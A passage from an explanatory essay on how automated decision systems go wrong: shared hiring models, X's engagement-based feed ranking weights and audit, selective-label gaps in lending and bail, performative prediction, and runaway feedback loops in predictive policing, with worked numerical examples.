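HMRC had considered the risk to eligible families beforehand. It expected to affect less than 1 percent of claimants and to cause them a "small additional administrational burden". It was right about the proportion, since 14,400 families are about 0.2 percent of the 6.9 million total. But each of those families had their payment stopped completely, and the percentage is a poor measure of that harm. If staff had run the payroll check first, the 5,327 families would have kept their money, and staff would have found an ineligible claim in nearly half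 of the remaining enquiries.

### When employers share a system

MiDAS and the travel checks each belonged to one institution. A vendor can sell one system to many institutions, and a person may then face the same mistake at each of them.

Suppose five employers each have a 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good candidate. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or 0.032 percent. If they share one model that always gives her the same result, the chance is 20 percent. Among 100,000 good candidates who apply to all five, about 32 would be rejected by all five if the errors were independent, and 20,000 if the employers shared the model. The total number of wrong rejections is 100,000 either way, but the shared model concentrates them on fewer people. With it, 80,000 candidates are never wrongly rejected, compared with about 33,000 when the errors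 are independent.

Researchers call this arrangement algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of farming a single crop. Jon Kleinberg, a co-author of the bail study, and Manish Raghavan discussed it in 2021, along with the common worry that a shared algorithm could lock an applicant out of a whole market. Kathleen Creel and co-authors including Rishi Bommasani and Connor Toups extended this objection, arguing that monoculture produces outcome homogenisation, in which the same people get the same result from every institution.

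Raghavan now thinks critics have overstated the danger. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that an employer with a vacancy usually fills it. With a fixed number of jobs, monoculture can therefore change who is left out but not how many people are. For example, if two firms with one job each both rank three candidates A, B, C, the first hires A and the second hires B. One person is left without a job, as would also happen if the firms ranked the three differently.

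This is a good reply to the simple arithmetic, which assumes that each employer has a fixed pass mark and will leave a post empty if nobody reaches it. It applies less well to a lender or a benefits office, which has no set number of places to fill. Even in hiring it is incomplete, because the same person can come last for years if the same ranking decides every round, while varied rankings would put different people last.

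Hedden and Raghavan take a different objection more seriously. Several algorithms of similar quality together contain more information than any one of them, and a single algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate over people it could learn something about. An employer could in principle combine the algorithms into one better system, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt whether this is practical.

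*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest measurement so far. It covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened with models from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the employer's current staff from random players. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8 percent of applications, which a person was then unlikely to read. The vendor reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect every application screened by pymetrics during that time.

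Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent were not recommended for any of them. If applicants had been rejected for each position independently at the average rate, the figure would be roughly 3 percent. Among those who applied to ten, 4 percent were rejected for all ten. The study's more careful baseline used each position's actual rejection rate, and total rejection was more common than under that baseline at every number of applications.

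For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. The rate of total rejection matched what independent decisions would produce, which they take as a sign that the excess may be specific to centralised screening. But the comparison is weakened by the experiment's design. The economists had made their applications about equally appealing, so there were few bad candidates for every firm to turn down. Real applicants differ in quality, and ten careful recruiters working separately would also agree in rejecting some of them. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so the 4 percent cannot be read as the share wrongly rejected everywhere.

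In a simulation, researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But when the researchers limited people to jobs that similar applicants had tried, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if rejections were independent. Partial monoculture seems to make a job search longer and more discouraging, a less severe harm than the permanent blacklist that critics fear.

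### Are uniform errors easier to fix?

A single faulty rule causes the same error in every case, so one correction can fix them all, whereas someone has to find and correct the mistakes that 200 caseworkers each make one at a time. Hedden and Raghavan argue similarly that discrimination should be easier to detect in shared hiring systems because every outcome follows from one ranking.

The child benefit case mostly supports the argument that errors with a shared cause are easier to correct. HMRC changed its process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging. By mid-November it had checked the open enquiries against payroll records and automatically restored 5,327 payments. This would have been much harder if each suspension had had a different cause. The National Audit Office found that 76 percent of eligible families had their cases resolved by mid-November, and 93 percent by the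 end of December. In the restarted scheme, HMRC checks payroll records first and gives parents a month to reply before it suspends payments. It used a single exclusion to remove Northern Irish travellers to Ireland from the scheme.

Yet HMRC's own monitoring did not find the fault. It counted ineligible claims and money saved, and it saw no overall increase in complaints about Child Benefit checks. HMRC learned of the problem from the press, members of Parliament and phone calls from parents, who noticed when their regular payments stopped.

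In Michigan the error was just as uniform and lasted nearly two years. Many claimants were no longer receiving benefits when MiDAS accused them, so they had no missed payment to alert them, and notices went to old addresses or online accounts they no longer checked. Lawyers eventually noticed a surge of appeals in which the accusations didn't hold up. The agency could then cancel findings in bulk, but this couldn't undo a foreclosure or bankruptcy.

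In hiring, the use of one vendor's models by many employers hid errors from the people best placed to find them. US regulators may investigate if a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group and the gap is statistically significant. Across all the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and the vendor's published analysis had found no cause for concern. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, about 11 percent of the positions they could test failed the standard for Black applicants. Those positions had received 26 percent of Black applicants' applications. The researchers could find this only because one company's database held all the decisions, and they needed that company's permission to look. An applicant rejected by ten employers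 cannot tell whether the rejections came from a shared error or from ten separate decisions.

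## How a feed ranks posts by engagement, and what that selects

A feed also applies one rule to millions of people, but each person gets a different list because the rule uses predictions about that person. This is easiest to follow on X, formerly Twitter, which has published much of the code behind its For You feed. X released a first version in 2023, an update in September 2025 and a rewritten system in January 2026. On 13 August 2026 it added its ranking formula's weights, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*.

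### From a few thousand posts to 35

According to X (2026), the software first gathers candidate posts from two sources: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from other accounts that a machine-learning model picks as promising. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, the software starts with a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 after scoring and shows the user 35.

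For each candidate, a second model makes about sixty predictions. They include the chance that this user will like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it, and the number of seconds they will spend looking at it. The model bases these predictions on how similar people treated similar posts, as Brown explains. A formula then combines the predictions into one score:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

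Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a particular action, and each w is the weight X gives to that action. These are some of the weights from August 2026.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Report | −234 |

The figure for "not interested" comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary on the releases by Mick, an X user. By December 2026 X had changed that figure to −55.72 and raised the weight of a like to 0.708, so any such table soon goes out of date.

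JOPR points out that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of what other users have done. After the August release, many people misread the weights, dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions also need large weights to matter. If a user likes one post in 20 and replies to one in 200, likes and replies add the same amount to the score on average, even though a reply has ten times the weight.

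### How a quarrel beats a photograph

Suppose Priya opens X, and the top post in her feed could be either a photograph of a garden or a jibe about the party she votes for. She would probably like the photograph and scroll on, but the jibe might tempt her to reply.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden photograph | 20% | 1% | 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.150 |
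| Political jibe | 5% | 4% | 0.5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.225 |

The feed ranks the jibe first, although Priya is four times as likely to like the photograph. With these probabilities, the jibe ranks higher whenever a reply has more than five times the weight of a like, because (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.04 − 0.01) = 5. In August 2026 a reply had 10 times the weight of a like. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives a reply's weight in 2023 as 13.5, which was 27 times that of a like. Under the 2023 weights, the jibe would have scored 0.565 and the photograph 0.235. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75 that year.

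Other parts of the August formula could put the photograph ahead of the jibe. If the model predicted a 1 in 3,000 chance that Priya would report the jibe, the jibe's score would fall to 0.147, just below the photograph's. The photograph would also win if Priya and the gardener followed each other. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes how X began to favour posts from mutual followers in July 2026. JOPR found that the code adds 15 to the reply weight for mutual followers' original posts, which would raise the photograph's score to 0.300. Because the boost applies to the reply weight, it adds almost nothing to the score of a friend's post that nobody is likely to answer.

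After adding up the score, X multiplies it by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author, or if the post is a reply or a repost. A stranger's jibe would still outscore the photograph, by 0.169 to 0.150. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 percent of its score and a third keeps 43.75 percent. Another step thins out posts that are too similar to each other. X can also lift a post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place, to find out whether users like it. Finally, visibility filters drop some posts, applying 26 more checks to strangers' posts than to those from followed accounts.

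### What the code audit of X found

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) published an audit of X's code in November 2026. They examined the September 2025 release, which is about 615,000 lines long, not the rewritten system whose weights appear above. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through the code until they reached either an explanation or a gap. They counted 13 gaps, which they call dead-ends. These are models, services, lists and settings that the running code needs but the release leaves out.

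The published code had a slot for each of 30 weights, but every slot held 0.0 because X loaded the real values separately when the system ran. Outsiders could therefore see which kinds of engagement the system predicted, but not which ones raised a post's score. X had also not released the model that made the predictions, which ran on another server.

The audit also corrects an older finding about paying users. In the 2023 code, if an author had bought a blue checkmark, their posts' scores were multiplied by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Even then, nobody could work out from those numbers how many more readers a post would gain. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, explains that reach could increase by less or more than the score, depending on the user and the post.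 In the 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer found that the boosts were either missing or left in code that no longer ran. The ranking model still received each author's paid status as an input, but the code did not show its effect.

X had also begun to use Grok, its own language model, to label posts as spam, violent or low-quality, among other things. The release did not define these labels. One label recorded whether a post leaned left or right. According to a comment in the code, it did not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict this, but they could not see what X's unreleased services did with the label.

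X has since published weights for its newer system. They show what that system rewards, but not what the audited system rewarded.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly exchanges between friends and relatives, over articles and videos that people consumed passively. It said this would be better for users' well-being. Documents leaked by Frances Haugen show that, to implement this, Facebook gave a like one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30.

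Counting comments made sense if the aim was conversation, but people also comment when they are furious. Facebook's own staff later warned that publishers and political parties were posting more divisive material because it did well under the new rules. Facebook kept adjusting the weights, and by late 2020 it had cut the weight of the angry-face emoji from the equivalent of five likes to zero. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* summarises these changes, which the Washington Post pieced together from leaked documents.

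### Impulse and considered choice

Meta's *Ranking and content* says Facebook aims to show people posts that they "find valuable". Like the hospitals that used cost to stand for illness, Facebook mostly has to infer what people value from something easier to record. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, inferred from what people do, from stated preferences, which people express when asked. Engagement-based ranking relies on revealed preferences. This is often sensible, because people can say they want serious journalism and then never open it, but it goes wrong when people act on impulse and wish they hadn't.

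Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan built a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, a platform's designers want to make users happy but can observe only how users behave. Each user has two sets of preferences, one impulsive and the other forward-looking.

In a simplified example, Tom opens an app to read his friends' news. After ten posts he has seen everything he came for, and on reflection he would rather stop. But each time he could stop, there is a probability p that the feed hooks him into reading one more post, so on average he reads another p / (1 − p) posts. If p is 0.5, he reads one extra post. If a redesign raises p to 0.9, he reads nine, and his visit grows from 11 posts to 19 without giving him anything he values. A redesign that showed him eight more posts from his friends could also produce a visit of 19 posts, so the number of posts he reads is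 not enough to distinguish the two redesigns.

A platform that measures only the length of each visit can't tell the two redesigns apart, even if it predicts Tom's behaviour more accurately. It might be able to tell them apart if it also tracked when he stays away, because if he can foresee how his visits will go, he may decide not to open the app at all. A feed can therefore lengthen each visit while driving people away.

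### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this theory in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* by asking 806 American Twitter users about tweets from their own feeds in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had chosen for each person, before the person could read them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked how angry, sad, anxious or happy each tweet's author sounded, how the tweet made the reader feel, and whether the reader wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also asked about hostility towards the other side. They had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

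The table gives the difference between the ranked feed and the chronological one in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Ranked tweets sounded angrier than chronological ones by 0.47 SD. If anger ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would sound angrier than about 68 percent of chronological tweets, or 77 percent among political tweets. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 SD. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08 SD).

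Users liked the ranked feed slightly better overall than the chronological one, which suggests that engagement ranking gives people some of what they want. The ranked feed made them feel happier, by 0.12 SD, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. They preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed, even though Twitter's own experiments had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the site. So for politics, the algorithm seems to have followed what people did rather than what they said they wanted.

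The chronological feed is a useful baseline because it already reflects a person's choice of whom to follow. Earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but this could have been because people follow emotional accounts. Milli and colleagues' design largely rules out that explanation, but it does not distinguish between the effects of reordering posts from followed accounts and adding posts from strangers. Users may also have found some of the accounts they follow through the ranked feed, and authors may have learned to write what it favours. The algorithm would then have shaped the baseline too, and its full effect would be larger than the one measured.

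The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Each answered questions on about twenty tweets in a row, which is very different from ordinary scrolling. The researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, redo the ratings of the tweets themselves, and got broadly the same results. The study measured reactions to single tweets on one day, not lasting changes in political attitudes, which field experiments have tested separately.

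### Ranking by what users say they want

To test a remedy, Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated and built a new feed from the ten the person most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility than Twitter's ranked feed, and more happiness.

As a side effect, the improved feed dropped tweets from the reader's opponents, which almost entirely explains why it was less partisan. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, but attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from their feelings after reading the engagement feed. So people want to read some insults, rather than reading them on impulse and regretting it, as long as the insults are aimed at the other side.

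The opposite can happen with groups other than political parties. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook, co-written by Mullainathan, in which engagement ranking showed people more content from their own race or religion and ranking by stated preference reduced it. Perhaps favouring one's own ethnic group is more of an impulse, and less of a deliberate choice, than favouring one's own party.

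A small pool of tweets could explain part of the side effect. The algorithm had picked about half of the twenty for engagement, so there may have been no civil arguments from opponents for readers who would have welcomed them. Milli and colleagues also tested a variant that put the less hostile tweet first when a reader wanted two equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without filling the feed with tweets from the reader's own side.

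Rating posts one at a time may also miss what people want from a feed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults separated the posts that draw engagement from those they thought a feed should put first, and they judged the feed as a whole, including its balance of views. Someone could reasonably turn down each tweet from an opponent and still object to a feed that had none. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people choose the values their feed should promote. The resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking, which means that ranking by engagement was unrelated to those values, rather than opposed to them.

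### Why replies cause trouble

Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues collected the algorithmic and followed-accounts feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024, and compared the values in the posts with those each user reported in a questionnaire. Posts from followed accounts tended to match the user's values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with them, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

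Epstein told 404 Media that the meaningful mismatch between people's values and the posts they engaged with was in replies, which made up only 6.8 percent of interactions. The study's summary in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), that people engage more with content they disagree with, is therefore too broad. The algorithm apparently learned a great deal from the few replies, especially those of Democrats, who replied to more of the posts that clashed with their values. Epstein doesn't know why the parties differed. X may have carried more right-wing content for Democrats to argue with.

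The study was observational, so it can't prove that the weight on replies caused the mismatch. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely conceded that it did. He said that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts that provoke people into responding, and that July's boost for friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He called this a "15x boost", but by JOPR's reading it adds 15 to a weight of 5, which quadruples it. The boost also leaves the score of the jibe in Priya's feed unchanged and only helps friends' posts outrank it. The size of the reduction in ragebait is Bier's own claim, but his account of the cause is hard to dismiss because he had good reason to blame something else.

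### Hiding toxic posts

If hostile posts hold people's attention, removing them should reduce use. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Participants installed a browser extension, which hid toxic content from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. That group spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements than the others. The posts and comments they wrote also became less toxic.

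The result suggests why a company might keep toxic posts even if nobody wants them in the feed. An engineer who tested such a filter and judged it by time spent or advertising revenue would conclude that it had made the product worse.

In a separate survey experiment, the same researchers found evidence that toxicity arouses curiosity, and that content can engage people without making them better off. Users may therefore engage with toxic posts without wanting to see more of them.

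### What else enters the ranking

X's formula, like the sample one that Brown reproduces, does not reward engagement alone. It subtracts points based on the predicted probability that a user will report the post, and in the example a tiny probability was enough to push the jibe down the feed. X also applies rules unrelated to what users enjoy. JOPR found a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, written to comply with electoral law, and a step that rearranges posts so that advertisements appear only beside suitable ones.

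X has begun to act against the behaviour that its reply weight encourages. Its December 2026 code contains labels for posts that fish for replies, and according to X's description of the labels, predicted replies to such posts earn no points. Mick thinks the rule is probably in force, but the public code does not include the final switch.

Engagement is still the main factor in the ranking, even with these additions. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe stated preferences, since few people answer surveys or press a "do not recommend" button, while every user constantly produces clicks and pauses. Some of the additions also serve long-term engagement. Brown observes that a varied feed usually keeps people more engaged over time, so a rule against repeating one author benefits the platform as well as the reader.

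Companies generally choose between versions of a feed by testing them on random groups of users and measuring, among other things, how many keep coming back. Return visits are a better target than clicks because a user's decision to open the app the next day is more considered than the decision to read one more post. But a user who dislikes the feed may still come back because their friends are there and they have nowhere else to find them.

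## How feedback loops entrench errors and tastes

Designers can correct a badly chosen target or weight if later data reveal the mistake. Often the data can't reveal it, because the system's own decisions determined what the data include. This can make a scoring system's errors permanent. In a feed, it can also entrench a user's taste, and it is hard to tell whether the user already had that taste or the feed created it.

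### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a bank turns Ana down for a loan she would have repaid. The bank will never discover its mistake, because she has no loan to repay. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), a study of credit scoring, explains that lenders therefore usually build new scorecards from the records of clients they accepted.

The bank therefore sees only one of its two kinds of error. It records a loss when a borrower defaults, and can tighten its rule in response, but it records nothing when it refuses someone who would have repaid. Police records have a similar gap, because officers who search one street make no arrests on the next.

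Bail records have the same gap, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that release often depends on money as well as on the judge. A defendant who can't raise bail stays in jail and has no chance to miss a court date, so the records used to train risk models will tend to contain too few poor defendants.

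*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small proof of how far wrong a model can go if it learns only from the people it accepted. To illustrate, suppose that every applicant would repay, but a lender starts out accepting only homeowners, who are a tenth of the total. All of them repay. When the lender retrains its model on these loans, the model becomes as confident as its settings allow that owning a home predicts repayment, although data on all applicants would have shown that it makes no difference. The other nine-tenths never get a loan, so each round of retraining confirms the original prejudice.

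Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping rejected applicants in the data and assuming the worst about them, within the limits the lender can put on their chance of repaying. In a simulated lending market, the method did almost as well as retraining with everyone's outcomes. It relies on the limits being right, and a lender that knows nothing about rejected applicants can only set the limits at 0 and 100 percent.

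A more direct remedy is to accept a few rejected applicants at random and track the outcomes. One South African lender did this with people who had narrowly failed its test. DWP's randomly chosen control group could serve a similar purpose for benefit fraud, because it includes claims that the model would not have flagged. Random acceptance costs money, though, and it is harder to defend when the risk is a violent crime rather than an unpaid loan.

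### When retraining settles

A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts, unlike in the story about homeowners, where the applicants never changed. If a bank thinks a borrower is risky, it may charge more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative and examine what happens when an institution keeps retraining its model on the results.

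Write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that the world produces while the institution uses that model. Let ℓ be the loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is. Retraining then follows the rule

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z is drawn from D(θₜ)

In words, each new model is the best fit to data that the last model shaped.

Suppose 6 percent of a bank's borrowers would default at its lowest interest rate. The bank charges more interest when it predicts more risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.4 points to the actual default rate. If its model predicts 6 percent, then 6 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 percent of borrowers default. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 8.4 percent, and about 9.4 percent default. The table compares this bank with one whose borrowers react three times as strongly.

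| Added defaults per point of predicted risk | First prediction | Second | Third | Fourth | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.0% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 9.7% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 6.0% | 13.2% | 21.8% | 32.2% | 100% |

In the first row, each correction is smaller than the one before, so retraining settles. In the second row, the corrections grow until the bank expects everybody to default.

More generally, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε is how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, γ is how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point, and β is how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model change. The bank uses squared error, for which γ and β are equal, so its retraining converges if a one-point change in prediction moves the default rate by less than one point.

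Without the condition, retraining may never settle. Imagine that police patrol a street whenever their model predicts burglaries there, and that burglars avoid any street with a patrol. The next model is trained on data from a quiet street and predicts no burglaries, so the police withdraw the patrol. The burglars return, the model after that predicts burglaries, and the police send the patrol back. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example that flips between 1 and 0 forever in the same way. In that example, a tiny change in the model can switch the outcome from one extreme to the other. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also illustrates how sudden jumps in the world's response can destabilise retraining. A survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), notes that the guarantee disappears if any one of its assumptions fails.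 Few institutions could check those assumptions, since they would need to know how people would react to models they have never used.

A model that has settled can also conceal harm. The first bank's final model predicts a 10 percent default rate, and 10 percent of borrowers default, so an auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong. Yet the interest the bank charged caused four in ten of those defaults. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, a stable model is close to the most accurate one available. That accuracy is useful to the bank, but it does not protect borrowers from the harm that the predictions help cause.

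### Two districts with nearly equal crime

The best-known loop of this kind is in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) considers two districts. An officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime on a visit to district A and an 11 percent chance in district B. The paper assumes that patrols should be proportional to crime, which would give A 10/21 of them, or 47.6 percent.

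Suppose the police start by splitting their patrols evenly between two districts. Each month, they divide the patrols according to the crimes that the previous month's patrols found.

| Monthly revisions | Share of patrols in A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 47.6% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 20 | 13% |
| 50 | 1% |

The first revision is exactly right. The second is wrong because A now has fewer patrols, so it would produce fewer records even if its crime rate were the same as B's. The records measure crime multiplied by patrols, but the police treat them as a count of crime. Each month the ratio of A's patrols to B's falls to 10/11 of its previous value, and nothing stops the decline.

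Ensign and colleagues model a police department that has one officer, covers two districts, A and B, and keeps all its old records. They picture an urn containing a red ball for every crime recorded in A and a black ball for every crime recorded in B. Each day they draw a ball to decide where the officer goes, put it back, and add another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. They prove that if B has the higher crime rate, every patrol goes there in the long run. If the two districts have identical crime rates, the final split of patrols is random and depends on the starting records and on luck in the early draws.

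The proof shows where the process ends but not how soon, and it may take a very long time if a department never discards a record. If both districts start with the same large number of balls, A's count must grow about ten-billion-fold before B's count is ten times A's. Discarding old records or giving them less weight speeds up the drift. The table assumes a department that uses only last month's records, while PredPol, the best-known commercial system, gives less weight to older crimes and trains on a limited window of data.

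One could also object to the aim of finding as many crimes as possible. A force with only that aim would be right to send all its officers to B. But then A would have no police, and every stop and search would happen to people in B because of a difference of one percentage point.

The correction is simple: the more often police visit a district, the more of its records the department throws away. If A gets 90 percent of patrols, the department discards 90 percent of the crimes that patrols find there, and only 10 percent of those they find in B. The records it keeps are then in the ratio

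(0.9 × 0.10 × 0.1) : (0.1 × 0.11 × 0.9) = 10 : 11

which is the true ratio of crime. The department can do this without changing the software, because it only filters what goes in.

Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues conclude that these reports weaken the loop but can't remove it entirely. In the example above, the remaining distortion is small. If reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, their formula gives A 46.4 percent of patrols in the long run instead of 47.6. The distortion grows with the difference in crime rates. They also used estimates of drug use in two parts of Oakland, California, where proportionate policing would send 56.7 percent of patrols to the area with more drug use. With patrol discoveries alone, the model sent 100 percent there. By the same formula, giving reports equal weight would reduce this to about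 60 percent.

When Ensign and colleagues ran PredPol's prediction method on the Oakland data, its allocations varied widely between runs, and it still seemed prone to runaway feedback when they added reported crimes. The correction brought the allocations close to the right ratio on average. These results assume that patrols and residents record crime at its true rate. The researchers warn that if they don't, the feedback loop remains and the correction may fail.

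### What happened when police used the software

The Oakland data came from an influential 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who had simulated the same loop with drug crime. Their study did not use predictions that PredPol had issued to a police force (The Markup, 2021). The evidence from real patrols is more mixed.

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, examined a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map of twenty boxes, 500 feet on each side, to patrol in their spare time. An algorithm picked the boxes on some days, chosen at random, and a human analyst picked them on the others. The officers didn't know whether the algorithm or the analyst had picked the boxes.

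The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Total arrests in each division stayed level or fell slightly. Inside the boxes, however, officers made about twice as many arrests on the algorithm's days. The algorithm's boxes also contained more crime, so Brantingham and colleagues compared arrests per 100 crimes:

| Division | Analyst's boxes | Algorithm's boxes |
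|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Only the difference in Foothill was statistically significant, and there the algorithm's boxes had fewer arrests per crime.

This is good evidence that the software did not make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did. It is weaker evidence on whether either was fair, because the analysts' maps and the officers' habits could already have been biased. The inputs also differed from those in the Oakland simulation. The Los Angeles algorithm learned from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, which victims mostly report, and an arrest did not raise a box's score. Brantingham and colleagues accept that there may be reason for pessimism about software that learns from arrests or offences that officers can choose to ignore.

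The trial's design also made a slow feedback loop almost impossible to detect. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated in the same streets, so any distortion that built up over months would have affected both. The researchers also had an interest in the outcome. Brantingham and Mohler had co-written the 2015 paper on the trial's effect on crime, and several of that paper's authors held a financial stake in PredPol, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*.

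*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied individual boxes. In November 2019 a large American police force added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used, which changed the boxes it sent to officers. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers had seen with similar ones they would have seen without the change. Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes where officers received the boxes. Reported traffic incidents seemed to rise, although that evidence is weaker.

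Those two results have opposite effects on the loop. If a patrol deters burglary, the box's burglary count falls and the software directs fewer patrols there, as in the example of the flipping patrol. If a patrol finds traffic offences that would otherwise go unrecorded, and the software counts them, the box's count rises and the software directs more patrols there. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes go into the prediction. She also found a wider gap between Black and white people in arrests for serious violent crime and in traffic arrests. The first gap widened because fewer white people were arrested, and the second probably because more Black people were. Jabri measured the effect of a patrol on a box, whereas the Los Angeles trial had compared whole days and the two ways of choosing boxes.

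Even victims' reports record crime unevenly. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research that simulated crime in Bogotá, where people in some districts are less likely to go to the police. The models predicted too few hot spots in those districts, whatever the true crime rate. This error would deprive victims of protection rather than subject residents to too many patrols.

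Semsar and colleagues simulated policing in Baltimore over 300 days to compare predictive policing with its usual alternative, hot spots policing, which sends officers wherever simple statistics show the most recorded crime. Both produced feedback loops. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate at first, but its bias grew faster, so it might become the worse of the two over a longer period. In some versions the loop sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods, which most critics would not expect. A city that replaces the software with an older method also based on crime records may keep much of the problem.

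### Three loops in a feed

A feed also records only how people respond to the posts it shows. But its users and the people who make the posts can change too, so it helps to separate three loops.

A recommendation system can show someone more of a subject because it has learned their taste, changed it, or rewarded creators for supplying it. Suppose Amir watches two fishing videos, and a month later a third of his feed is about fishing. He may always have liked fishing, or he may have been indifferent until a month of fishing videos gave him the taste, much as people who work with a biased AI can pick up its bias. Meanwhile, someone who makes camping videos may notice how well fishing videos do and start making them too.

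A record of Amir's clicks can't show whether the feed learned his taste for fishing videos or changed it, but an experiment could. Researchers would show extra fishing videos to a random group for a month, then give everyone the same unpersonalised mix of videos and count what they chose. If the feed had only learned tastes, the two groups would choose alike. If it had changed them, the first group would choose more fishing videos, and would still do so months later if the change was lasting. Everyone would need the same mix because data from the first month would otherwise keep the groups' feeds different. Even then, a feed can leave traces that are not tastes, such as the accounts that people still follow after X's algorithm is switched off.

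### The sleep reminders that kept people up

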